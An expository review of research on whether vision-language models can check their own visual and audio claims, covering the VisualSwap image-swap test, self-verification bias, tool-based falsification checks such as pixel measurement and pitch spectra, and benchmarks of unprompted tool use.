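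Part of the benefit seems to come from correcting a bias toward answering "yes". On a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading questions, LLaVA said "yes" 12 percentage points too often, and TACO removed almost all of that excess. Rewording the questions also helped, but on several tests, asking about one fact at a time brought most of the improvement alone. Wording also matters when a model tests its own claims, because both LLaVA and CogVLM2 often gave inconsistent answers to negative questions like "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly.

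For m claims in n wordings each, TACO needs m × n calls to the vision-language model and m + 2 calls to the language model. Ten claims in five wordings therefore take 50 calls to the vision-language model and 12 to the language model. Cropping the image region with the most doubtful claim and asking once more would often take less computation. TACO is also a fixed program that runs on every answer, although its scores could help select claims for an unprompted check.

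### VisualSwap and the second look

The idea that a model can correct itself by reconsidering its answer predates current vision-language models. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that, without outside feedback, language models had trouble correcting their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train "thinking" models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often contains remarks like "wait, let me check the figure again".

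A vision-language model without tools encodes the picture once, into image tokens. Each time the model writes a token, a mechanism called attention gives different weights to the earlier tokens, so looking again can only mean giving more weight to the same image tokens.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether this happens. Their method, VisualSwap, uses 800 pairs of similar images from four benchmarks of mathematics and expert knowledge. The two images in each pair share a question but differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as an angle marked 60° in one diagram and 50° in the other. Human annotators designed the changes, and an image generator drew them. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found every difference that mattered.

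The model first reasons about one image of a pair and answers the question. The software then replaces the image with the other one, keeps the reasoning, and appends a sentence saying that the model will check the figure again, from which the model continues. Its input contains freshly computed tokens for the new image, so it has the information it needs to notice the change.

All fifteen models tested did worse after the image swap. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% on the first images and 34.1% after the swap. It scored 84.4% on the new images when given them alone, so they weren't much harder. After the swap, it missed 447 of the 675 questions it had first answered correctly. In a separate run, Shi and colleagues replaced the image with an unrelated one, and the model detected the change only 35.6% of the time.

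Thinking models generally lost more than the corresponding "instruct" models, which reason less before answering. The instruct version of Qwen3-VL-32B fell by 17.9 points and the thinking version by 48.3. Larger size didn't help. The thinking version with 8 billion parameters fell by 39.4 points and the one with 235 billion by 54.6.

A user request to check the image again had a very different effect. Shi and colleagues swapped the image and kept the earlier reasoning as before, but they ended the model's turn and added the request as a user message. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

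| Model | First image, no swap | Swap, model announces a check | Swap, user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The largest model recovered almost completely, so the long reasoning didn't prevent it from using the new image. Both the message and the change of turn seem to matter. The largest thinking model scored 37.9% when the software inserted the markers for a new turn without a message, and 47.8% when the software inserted a warning about an image mismatch into the model's own turn.

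Scores also fell as the input included more of the earlier reasoning. On the questions from MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, the largest thinking model scored 93.5% with none of its earlier reasoning in the input, 75.0% with the first quarter, 53.5% with half, and 29.5% with all of it. Apparently, the longer the text about the old image, the more often the model relies on it instead of the new image.

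### What the attention measurements explain

Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to weak attention to the image. They measured attention on image tokens in several middle or later layers, averaged over the 100 tokens before and after the intervention. In one layer of the largest thinking model, the announced check raised the attention score by 1.07, compared with 2.21 for the user's request.

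These increases exaggerate the difference because the two runs started from different levels. The score went from 1.35 to 2.41 after the announcement and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the request. In another layer, the final scores were almost identical, at 1.20 and 1.21. So the amount of attention probably doesn't fully explain the 51-point gap in accuracy.

A direct intervention gives better evidence that attention plays some part. Shi and colleagues doubled the weight on image tokens while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote its continuation. Its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, still below the 67.5% it reached after a user's request. The remaining gap may be due to what the model attends to and how it weighs conflicting text.

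### Limits of the test

VisualSwap inserts a sentence that the model didn't choose to write, so Shi and colleagues also swapped images at points where models had announced a check on their own. Accuracy was about the same or lower. They couldn't run the main test on closed commercial models, whose interfaces don't let outsiders insert text into an unfinished response. Gemini 3 Flash did well in the version with a user's request, scoring 86.1% compared with 88.5% without a swap, but that version doesn't test checks the model announces itself. None of the models had tools. A crop would add new image tokens to the input, which might affect a model more than its own announcement does.

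The test is somewhat artificial, because images don't normally change while a model is reasoning, so a model could reasonably trust its own notes. But a real misreading creates the same conflict between the text and the picture. It is also harder to correct in one respect, because the model has already failed on that image once, whereas the largest thinking model could read most of the swapped images correctly when it saw them alone.

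### Training a model to look again

One reply to VisualSwap is that models could learn to take a real second look. *Reflect to Inform* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this with a method called Visual Re-Examination. The model first answers each training question eight times. It then receives the image again with its own reasoning and writes a reflection. If the first answer was wrong, the model is prompted to correct it. If the first answer was right but other attempts failed, the model is prompted to recheck it, and if all eight were right, to add more supporting detail. Only examples that end in the right answer go into the training data.

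Lv and colleagues train a model with supervised fine-tuning on about 80,000 examples, then with GRPO. The reward gives 0.6 for a right answer and 0.4 for a reflection that seems to get new information from the image, with deductions for bad formatting. A final round of fine-tuning uses problems the model had failed earlier. On V*, which tests small details in large photographs, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 83.8%. Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two models of the same size that use image tools, scored 82.2% and 81.8%. Lv and colleagues also show that the trained model's attention to the image rises when it writes its reflections.

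These results make it plausible that training can help, but they leave open whether the second look is responsible. The judge that rewards reflections is a text-only model, so it can't check whether the details they describe are in the image. The training questions included about 20,000 from a V* dataset, and the comparisons don't include a model trained on the same questions without writing reflections. The prompts also required a reflection, so the model didn't have to decide when one was needed. A swap test on the trained model would answer the main question more directly.

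VisualSwap included VL-Rethinker-7B, a model that other researchers had trained to reflect on its answers. Before the image swap, it scored 56.8%, compared with 48.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. After the swap, it scored 27.5%, compared with 29.4% for Qwen. The training had improved its answers without making it better at noticing a changed image.

Another approach is to correct a false statement before the rest of the reasoning builds on it. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's reasoning into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. A detector looks for the first perception step that doesn't match the image. The model is then told to rewrite that step based on the image, with a fixed limit on retries, and it continues from the corrected text. This reduced the share of unfaithful perception steps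 in several models without lowering the accuracy of their final answers.

The method fits the VisualSwap finding that a short stretch of stale text does less damage than a long one. It also deals with errors that an outcome reward can miss, when a model gives a false description but still reaches the right answer. However, it relies on a detector to find the errors, which is also difficult. Uppaal and colleagues compared several vision-language models with human annotators as judges of faithfulness. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, correlated with the annotators at 0.93 on which steps were about perception, but only 0.69 on which of those steps were faithful. If a strong model has this much trouble, a detector will probably miss some false steps and flag some true ones.

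### When the verifier makes the same mistake

Checking an answer in a fresh context removes the long reasoning that seems to trap models in VisualSwap. The model sees only the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is right. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open vision-language models on five sets of questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

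Such a verifier adds little information. Suppose that 80% of first answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 71% of the wrong ones, 16% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 20% before the check. If it accepted only 10% of the wrong ones, that share would be 3%.

General leniency doesn't fully explain why models accept their own wrong answers. Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. After adjusting for lenient verifiers and for errors that are easy to believe, the odds that a verifier would accept a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

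Hiding the first answer didn't solve this either. When the models answered again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. A second attempt of this kind can therefore expose at most 21% of the errors, and the model would still have to resolve each disagreement correctly. More attempts help only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so they won't help if a model misreads a scan the same way every time.

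A model's second look at an image relies on the same encoder, image tokens and habits learned in training as its first. If the encoder has lost a detail, as with the stripes in the AllSpark Team's shoe photograph, another look at the same tokens is unlikely to find it. An error is easier to correct when the tokens contain the right information but the language model failed to use it, because a new question may lead the model to use it.

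Using the verdict as feedback can make matters worse. In a five-round loop, the model answered, judged its answer and revised it based on the verdict. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end, and the verifier had accepted them. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday pictures, since false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on the general image benchmarks that Jin and colleagues sampled.

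Narrower questions worked better. In one experiment, whenever a second attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, the model reduced the disagreement to the smallest visual difference between the two. For example, if one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question becomes which side the shadow is on. The same model then answered that question in a fresh context without seeing either diagnosis, and a fixed rule decided whether the result supported the accepted answer. This attempt at falsification used no tools, and it withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers the verifier had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones.

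If withdrawing a right answer does as much harm as withdrawing a wrong one does good, the break-even formula b / (f + b) applies, and the procedure helps overall only when more than about a third of accepted answers are wrong. The counts from this experiment imply that 57% were wrong.

Jin and colleagues developed the idea into a method called MirageCheck, which also has the model choose between the two answers, presented in random order, using only the recorded observation. It lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hides the first answer, and it improved accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers. But the observation still comes from the same encoder, so the method can't recover details the encoder loses. A program that measures the pixels can provide more independent evidence, because its mistakes have different causes.

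## Which tool checks can show that an identification is wrong?

A program that measures pixels or frequencies makes different mistakes from the model, but it helps only if its result depends on which identification is right. Suppose a model says that a logo has three stripes, and the most likely alternative is four. Counting the bright bands across the logo can settle the question, but measuring the logo's whole width can't, however accurate the measurement.

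### How much a result should change the answer

The likelihood ratio compares how well two identifications predict a result:

likelihood ratio = P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

Multiplying the claim's odds before the check by this ratio gives its odds after the check. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio far below 1 lowers them greatly.

Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to a logo having three stripes and a 30% chance to it having four. It could enlarge the logo and look again for three stripes, or run a script that counts bright bands. The error rates in this table are invented for illustration.

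| Check | Result | Probability if three | Probability if four | Likelihood ratio | Chance of three afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge and ask | "Yes, three" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Enlarge and ask | "No" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 37% |
| Count bands | Three | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 96% |
| Count bands | Four | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 11% |

When the model is shown an enlarged logo and asked to confirm its identification, a "yes" barely changes the odds that the identification is correct, because the model would usually say yes to a four-stripe logo too. Counting the stripes can show that the identification is wrong, and would catch most errors.

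If there are only two candidates and the model switches its answer after every contradiction, its fix rate (f) is 20% with the question and 90% with the script. Its break rate (b) is 5% with either. A check improves accuracy only when the first answer's chance of being wrong is above b / (f + b), which is 20% for the question and about 5% for the script.

Vision-language models tend to say yes to confirming questions. Hu and Liu, in *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, had GPT-4o find the object that a phrase describes, such as "the red mug on the left". A detector proposed several boxes, and the model judged each box separately. Only one could be right, but in 45.5% of cases the model accepted more than one. In those cases, it accepted 4.2 out of 7.0 boxes on average.

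The same questions were more useful when Hu and Liu compared the answers across candidates. When the model accepted exactly one box, it was right 80.8% of the time. Discarding the rejected boxes and then choosing among the rest raised overall accuracy to 71.7%, from 62.1% for a single choice among all the boxes.

A model therefore needs to know the rival answers before it can choose a good test. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) describes a system that plans its observations from the question and the candidate answers, before it has access to the image. It has to observe an attribute if the candidates are colours, or a spatial relation if they are positions. Planning without the image may also keep a first impression from influencing the choice of test.

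Sometimes the result fits neither candidate. If the candidate logos have three and four stripes but the script counts six, it may have measured the wrong region, or the correct logo may not be among the candidates.

### A4 or B-flat 4?

Suppose a model hears a note as A4, at 440 Hz, and its second choice is B-flat 4, at 466 Hz. Asking whether the recording sounds like an A is a confirming check. To try to falsify the identification, the model would compute a spectrum, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency, and check which of the two frequencies has the peak.

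A spectrum of a window lasting T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T Hz apart. For measuring peaks accurately, Smith's *Spectral Audio Signal Processing* (2011) recommends a longer window, with at least 1.5 cycles of the difference frequency. The window has to be longer still if it fades in and out, as most analysis windows do.

| Notes | Frequencies | Gap | Window by the 1/T rule | Window by Smith's rule |
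|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 and B-flat 4 | 440 and 466 Hz | 26 Hz | 0.04 s | 0.06 s |
| A3 and B-flat 3 | 220 and 233 Hz | 13 Hz | 0.08 s | 0.11 s |
| A2 and B-flat 2 | 110 and 116.5 Hz | 6.5 Hz | 0.15 s | 0.23 s |

A 0.1-second window can separate frequencies about 10 Hz apart, which is enough to distinguish A4 from B-flat 4 but not A2 from B-flat 2, two octaves lower. Each octave down halves the gap in hertz, so the window has to be twice as long. For the lower pair, a 0.1-second spectrum shows one broad peak that fits either note, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

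A script can hide this limit by adding silence to the end of the sound. If it pads 0.1 seconds to a full second, the spectrum has a value for every hertz instead of every ten. But MIT's *Overview of spectral analysis* explains that padding only changes the spacing of the values. The resolution still depends on the length and shape of the original window, so a model may treat a peak at "116 Hz" as more precise than it is.

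Two frequencies much closer together than 1/T can in principle be separated if the sound consists of two ideal sine waves with no noise, according to DSPRelated's *Frequency Resolution*. A single clean note is easier to measure than two simultaneous ones, because a script can locate the centre of a peak to within less than the peak's width.

A tool can also distinguish A2 from B-flat 2 by their overtones. Their fourth harmonics are at 440 Hz and 466 Hz, which are far enough apart to separate in a 0.1-second window if the harmonics are strong enough to measure.

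The limit matters for short notes but makes little difference for a note that lasts five seconds. Liessens Dujardin and colleagues tested a conventional pitch program that analyses windows of 256 milliseconds. It scored 13 points lower on a set of notes ranging from very short to sustained than on five-second notes.

### The right note in the wrong octave

The strongest peak in a spectrum isn't always the pitch. A3 has its lowest peak at 220 Hz and further peaks at 440, 660 and 880 Hz. If the 440 Hz peak is the strongest, a script that reports the strongest peak returns A4 instead of A3.

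The script can test this by looking for peaks at odd multiples of half the reported frequency. A real A4 has peaks at 440, 880 and 1,320 Hz, but none at 220, 660 or 1,100 Hz. A clear peak at 660 Hz therefore refutes the claim that the sound is a single A4. Checking 660 Hz is safer than checking only 220 Hz, because a real sound can lack its lowest peak, as *Wave-shape function analysis* (2016) mentions.

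The peak at 660 Hz doesn't prove that the note is A3 alone, since A3 and A4 together produce peaks at the same frequencies. To tell these cases apart, the script would have to compare the strengths of the peaks with those the instrument produces when it plays one note, which is much harder.

Some pitch programs make the opposite error. Autocorrelation compares a sound with a delayed copy of itself and finds the delay that matches best. A 440 Hz tone repeats every 1/440 of a second, so it also matches after 2/440 of a second, and the program may report 220 Hz. The same check at 660 Hz exposes the error, because this time the peak is missing. *Comparison of fundamental frequency estimators with subharmonic voice signals* (2025) reports that setting a minimum frequency of 60 Hz prevented some such errors in voice recordings. The minimum only excludes candidates below 60 Hz, so it doesn't prevent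 the program from choosing a wrong octave above that.

A second program of the same type may repeat the mistake. Methods that follow the pitch over time do better, and *Bayesian Pitch Tracking Based on the Harmonic Model* (2019) reduces octave errors this way. The choice of program also depends on the recording. Basic Pitch, a neural network that transcribes notes, still scored 88.8% with the background sounds that misled the conventional program in the tests by Liessens Dujardin and colleagues. On slightly detuned notes, the conventional program did better, scoring 98.1% against 73.1% for Basic Pitch. Running every audio tool at once, instead of choosing among them, can lower accuracy.

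Developers can miss octave errors if they score only the name of the note. *SwiftF0* (2025) explains that a common measure, raw chroma accuracy, accepts a C in any octave when the right note is a C. Liessens Dujardin and colleagues found that some of the audio language models they tested were often off by exactly one octave, an error this measure would count as correct.

### Checks for images

| Check | What it can refute | Cost | Typical failure |
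|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and enlarge | A small detail, such as a digit or a shape | A short call and the tokens for the crop | The model crops the wrong place or sees what it expects |
| Pixel measurement | A length, angle, position or brightness | A few lines of code | The script measures between the wrong points |
| Colour sampling | A named colour, or a claim that two colours match | A few lines of code | Lighting or compression has shifted the colours |
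| Edge or line overlay | A claim that something is straight, aligned or separated by a border | A few lines of code and another look | The model misreads the picture it has drawn on |
| Counting by segmentation | A number of objects | A specialist model | The tool merges or misses objects in a crowd |
| Text recognition | The wording of a sign, label or display | A specialist model | The tool confuses similar characters in blurred text |

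*OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models nine tools, including web search and most of the tools in the table. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, this added only $0.34 per thousand questions to the cost of the model's tokens, which rose from $0.58 to $0.92, excluding the cost of running the tools. The model made about 12 tool calls for each additional question it got right.

**Crops** give the model new image tokens, but it still has to interpret them. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use what a crop shows by replacing the requested crops with crops from random places in the same image. On V*, a test of small details, DeepEyes scored 83.3% with real crops and 83.8% with random ones. Its preference for the right option over the strongest wrong one, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose by an average of 0.41 after a real crop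 and 0.36 after a random one, so most of the change for this model came from zooming in anywhere.

Qwen3-VL-8B depended much more on the crop's content. The same preference rose by 0.20 after a real crop and by 0.001 after a random one. When every crop was random, its accuracy fell from 91.1% to 30.4%, partly because it kept making new crops until it had no calls left.

A crop can also be too small to be useful. *Meissa* (2026), a paper on training models to use medical tools, describes an untrained model that kept cropping its own crops until a 439×434-pixel image had shrunk to an unreadable 68×24 pixels.

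**Pixel measurements** are often more decisive because code can make the comparison itself. Suppose two lines in a drawing look equal, but a script measures them as 200 and 212 pixels long. If it locates each end to within 2 pixels, the measured difference is off by at most 8 pixels, so the lines aren't equal. Perspective complicates this in photographs, where two objects of the same size can have different lengths.

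**Colour samples** need a margin for error. A script may return #8F8F8F and #909090 for two grey patches, a difference of one level out of 255 in each colour channel. In an uncompressed drawing, this shows that the patches differ. In a JPEG, the same result is almost no evidence that they differ, because compression can shift the average colour of a whole region by several levels. Averaging over more pixels doesn't correct that shift.

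**Overlays** make a position or shape easier to judge. When Hu and Liu drew a grid over pictures arranged in rows and columns, GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the object in a given cell rose from 47.2% to 95.0%. Edge overlays are less reliable on compressed images, where a grey fringe between two regions can look like a border.

**Counting** gets harder as the number of objects grows, even with a segmentation tool, which outlines each object separately. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave the exact count on one benchmark that Zhou, Yang and colleagues used.

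| Objects in the image | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 42.3% | 73.8% |
| 11–20 | 28.8% | 59.2% |
| 21–50 | 5.0% | 32.9% |
| 51–100 | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| More than 100 | 3.5% | 6.5% |

A tool count of 8 is reasonable evidence against a claim of 11, but a count of 80 is weak evidence against a claim of 83. A count of 80 may still refute a claim of 200.

**Text recognition** is a natural test when the candidates are different strings, such as "Exit 14" and "Exit 41". However, some recognition tools, such as DeepSeek-OCR (an option in OpenVLHarness), are also vision-language models. They could share the main model's tendency to complete familiar words, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it seems.

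### When the tool is at fault

Zhou, Yang and colleagues analysed 9,893 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly despite having tools. Kimi K3 labelled the main cause of each failure, and its labels agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled cases. Incorrect tool output caused 75% of the failures in counting and locating objects. Correct output that the model ignored or couldn't use caused only 3% to 8% of failures in each of the four task areas.

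A tool is especially misleading when it returns a positive result whether or not the claim is true. *Meissa* reports that the medical segmentation tool BioMedParse marks an area for many requests even when the requested structure is absent. The likelihood ratio of such a mark is therefore close to 1, but the model used it as proof and changed a correct visual judgement. Liu and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which false "not detected" messages made a model less certain about plainly visible objects.

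The same tools do less harm when a stronger model uses them. Going by the counts that Zhou, Yang and colleagues report, their tools corrected roughly 38% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers and made 16% of its right answers wrong. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures are about 34% and 4%. The gap between 16% and 4% probably comes from which tools each model chose and how well it judged their results.

### When the model misreads the result

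The share of ignored results in OpenVLHarness may be low because of how the software presents them. For example, it returns a detection as a labelled picture with a short description, the number of objects and their coordinates. Adding this presentation and fuller tool instructions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score across 22 benchmarks from 40.8% to 44.2%.

*Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of presentation more directly. Its method, Perception Programs, rewrites a tool's output as structured text. In one task, multi-view reasoning, a model sees two photographs of a scene and has to say whether the camera moved left or right. A tool computes how far each part of the picture has shifted and normally returns the result as a coloured map. A Perception Program divides that map into a grid and lists each cell's position with the word "left" or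 "right".

| Model | Photographs only | With the coloured map | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 41.35% | 45.11% | 86.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.12% | 33.83% | 63.91% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.90% | 67.66% | 93.98% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 45.86% | 75.18% | 94.73% |

The map and the text come from the same tool output, so the tool can't be the reason the results differ between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with the map than without it. The two small models also received a worked example, which may be why they outscored the larger ones.

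In another test, Janjua and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini to write down the values in a depth map, which shows how close each part of a scene is to the camera. The model got the order of the regions roughly right on a 3×3 grid, but on finer grids its ordering soon had almost no relation to the true one.

The text makes the task easier and more legible, since code has already reduced thousands of shifts to a few words. This helps in a check, because a script that prints "largest distance from a straight line: 14 pixels" gives the model less to misread than a picture of the two lines would.

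Presenting a tool's output better doesn't correct errors in it, though. In a task that involved matching points between two pictures, the text gave a similarity score for each of four candidates, but GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose only from 53% to 64%. Choosing the highest score is easy, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the scores.

A model can also reject evidence it seems able to see. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Google's Gemini Flash models tools for drawing, cropping and comparing parts of optical illusions. The prompt specified which tools to use for each type of question. Some images were altered so that the illusion no longer held. In the Hering illusion, for instance, straight lines look bent, but in an altered version the lines really are bent.

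The models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place and cropped the region around it. The target line clearly curved away from the reference, but the models often still answered that the target was straight. When comparing colours, they distinguished the codes #8F8F8F and #909090 but then called the colours effectively the same. At other times, they treated a difference caused by JPEG compression as real.

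Wang and Wang suspect that the models had seen many genuine illusions in training and almost no altered ones. They describe what they saw in the transcripts but don't count how often each error occurred. The rules of the competition they entered also banned automatic measurement in the line-drawing task, so the study doesn't show whether a printed distance would have changed the answers.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with pictures that contradict expectations, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. They supplied crops and enlarged views of the right region, so a badly placed crop couldn't explain the errors. The more helpful of the two views raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points and GPT-5's by 4.5. For six open models, the effect ranged from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 0.5. On counting questions,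 neither view helped on average. The prompts mentioned what is normally true of the object, which made the test harder than most ordinary use.

One possible explanation is that the evidence reaches the model but has too little influence on its answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the information needed for the right answer from the middle layers of three models, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers.

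Developers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by giving the model a tool result they know is correct. If the model's answer is still wrong, a more accurate tool won't help, but clearer tool output or training the model might.

### Claims without a cheap decisive check

Some identifications don't depend on any single feature that a tool can measure. The style of a painting, for example, involves many features that are only somewhat more common in one style than in another. Features of the same painting are rarely independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. Five features with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply to 7.6, which would be fairly strong evidence if they were independent. The model also has to judge most of these features with the same encoder that produced its first answer.

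Whether a tool check can show that an identification is wrong depends on the species. Poison ivy normally has three leaflets to a leaf and Virginia creeper five, so counting leaflets is an easy and useful test. Some mushrooms differ mainly in their spores, which no processing of a photograph of the cap will reveal.

The model also has to know what the difference between the candidates means. *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), which trains models to use tools on medical images, describes a case where all three tools returned correct, informative results, but the model gave the wrong answer because it lacked the medical knowledge to interpret them.

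Searching for similar labelled pictures can supply some of that knowledge. In tests by Zhou, Yang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 26 points higher with tools than without on the questions where it used image search, and 5 points higher on the others. The model chose when to search, so these figures don't isolate the effect of image search. Search is slower than a short script, and it is seldom decisive because it can return a lookalike.

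If several candidates remain after the available checks, the model shouldn't treat one of them as confirmed. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) proposes that the model report the ambiguity. For a photograph of a mushroom cap, the model could name the two species that fit and say that a spore print is needed to tell them apart.

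## Do models check without being asked, and how is that measured?

Models with image tools often use them without being asked. On Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)*, a benchmark of hard questions about images, the thinking version of OpenAI's GPT-5 called a tool in 99.5% of tasks, while some other models did so in fewer than 20%. These figures don't show whether models check their claims. A tool call may be a first look at the image instead of a check, and the model might have answered correctly without it.

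### The same question in four conditions

A sound test would give a model each item in four conditions:

- No tool: the model answers from the image or recording alone.
- Unasked: a tool is available with a neutral description, such as "runs Python code and returns the output", but neither the user nor the system prompt recommends using it.
- Asked: the tool is the same, and the user requests a check before the answer.
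- Forced: the software runs a suitable check itself and adds the result to the model's input.

The no-tool answers show where a check is needed, and the unasked condition shows whether the model runs one. If the model does much better when asked to check, it can check but doesn't on its own. If only the forced check helps, the model probably has trouble choosing or running the right check. If the model is still wrong after a forced check returns a correct result, the problem is how it uses evidence.

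Many of the test items should give a wrong first impression that a quick check can correct. For Gemini 3 Flash, which tends to answer A4, recordings of other notes would work well. The altered optical illusions that Wang and Wang used are another good source. A model can't tell a genuine illusion from an altered one without measuring, so it should check both. The test also needs items that the model reliably gets right, such as a large printed word, to show whether it skips needless checks.

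The test should also include both requests that hint at a need to measure and requests that don't. A question about the exact colour of a wall gives that hint, whereas a request for a photo caption may produce the same claim about the colour without it. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which tests how proactive multimodal models are, found that they did worse when the prompt included conversation histories or worked examples. A check rate measured on isolated questions may therefore not hold in long conversations.

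### Five measures

Call an item "failed" if the model gets it wrong without tools, and "passed" if it gets it right. Five measures then describe how the model checks:

- the check rate on failed items in the unasked condition
- the check rate on passed items in the unasked condition
- the gap between the check rates in the asked and unasked conditions
- the refutation share, which is the share of checks that could have shown the claim to be wrong
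- the revision rate, which is how often the model changes its answer after a result that contradicts it

The refutation share is the hardest to score, because someone has to judge what a check would have shown if the claim had been false. With matched items, software can test this by running the same tool call on the paired item, for which the rival answer is true. A script that prints the length of a recording gives the same output for A4 and G4, so it couldn't have refuted either answer. A script that computes the frequency gives 440 Hz for A4 and 392 Hz for G4. Crops are harder to score this way because the model may read the two enlarged pictures the same way even though they differ.

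The revision rate needs a companion test with false tool results. Otherwise, a model that believes every result would get a perfect score.

It can also be hard to tell whether a tool call is a check, since the model may not have written down its claim first. Asking for a provisional answer would solve this, but it might also prompt the model to check. It is less intrusive to take the model's most common no-tool answer as its likely first impression. This requires several attempts per item, which also helps separate real failures from chance errors. The test also needs a fair number of failed items. With 100 of them and a check rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points.

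### Why accuracy hides the behaviour

Let q be the share of failed items, C_F and C_P the check rates on failed and passed items, f the fix rate and b the break rate. Accuracy with an available tool is then roughly

(1 − q)(1 − C_P × b) + q × C_F × f

Very different models can reach the same total. The results in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 80% | 50% | 80% |
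| Right with a tool, unasked | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Check rate on failed items | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Check rate on passed items | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Checks that could refute the claim | No checks made | 100% | 0% |
| Right with a tool, asked | 96% | 90% | 80% |

Model A never checks on its own, although it could correct most of its errors. Model B checks mainly where it needs to and fixes 80% of the errors it checks. Model C checks everything with measurements that can't reveal an error.

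All three models score 80% with a tool. Comparing that score with the no-tool score shows how the tool affects Model B's score, but it doesn't distinguish A from C. A needs training to start checking, while C needs training to choose better checks.

### What the image-tool benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks report little more than accuracy. *TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) has 1,215 questions in 13 tasks meant to require image tools, such as reading rotated text and spotting the differences between two pictures. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% with a code tool and about 27% without one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.9%, the highest of the other models without tools.

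Some of these tasks would suit a test of unprompted checking. In one, the model estimates how much of a picture an object covers, and the wrong options differ from the right value by eight percentage points. An estimate by eye can easily be off by that much, while a segmentation tool can measure the area accurately enough to identify the right option. But the main results don't include how often each model used its tools. Because Li and colleagues chose tasks that seemed to need tools, the benchmark also isn't designed to detect needless checks.

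*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a call rate, the share of tasks in which a model used at least one tool. The benchmark, which is unrelated to the similarly named VTCBench, has 680 questions and 32 image operations, including rotation, edge detection and area measurement. The call rate was 93% to 94% for GPT-5.2, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and 65% for GPT-4o.

These are rates for models that had instructions to use tools. The default system prompt tells the model to list the details that need clarifying or measuring, apply one tool, review the result and repeat until it has enough information. Zhu, Dong and colleagues also tried a one-sentence prompt that only describes the model as an assistant that solves visual problems "using image processing tools". The three models they compared scored lower with it. They compared accuracy but not call rates, so the result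 doesn't show whether the models checked less often or just less well.

The benchmark also measures efficiency, the share of a model's tool calls that belong to the shortest chain leading to its final answer. GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2 calls per task, of which 2.2 were in that chain. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.9, of which 1.2 were in the chain, and scored ten points higher. Low efficiency suggests a lot of trial and error, but the measure could also penalise good checks. If a model reads a dial and then confirms the reading by measuring the needle's angle, the measurement may not be part of the shortest chain.

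VisualToolBench comes closest to measuring unprompted tool use. *Beyond Seeing* (Guo, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 1,204 tasks in medicine, finance, sports and other areas. According to Scale, the important information is often hidden, rotated or badly framed. The tasks leave the need for tools implicit, and the benchmark reports "proactivity", the share of tasks in which a model makes at least one tool call.

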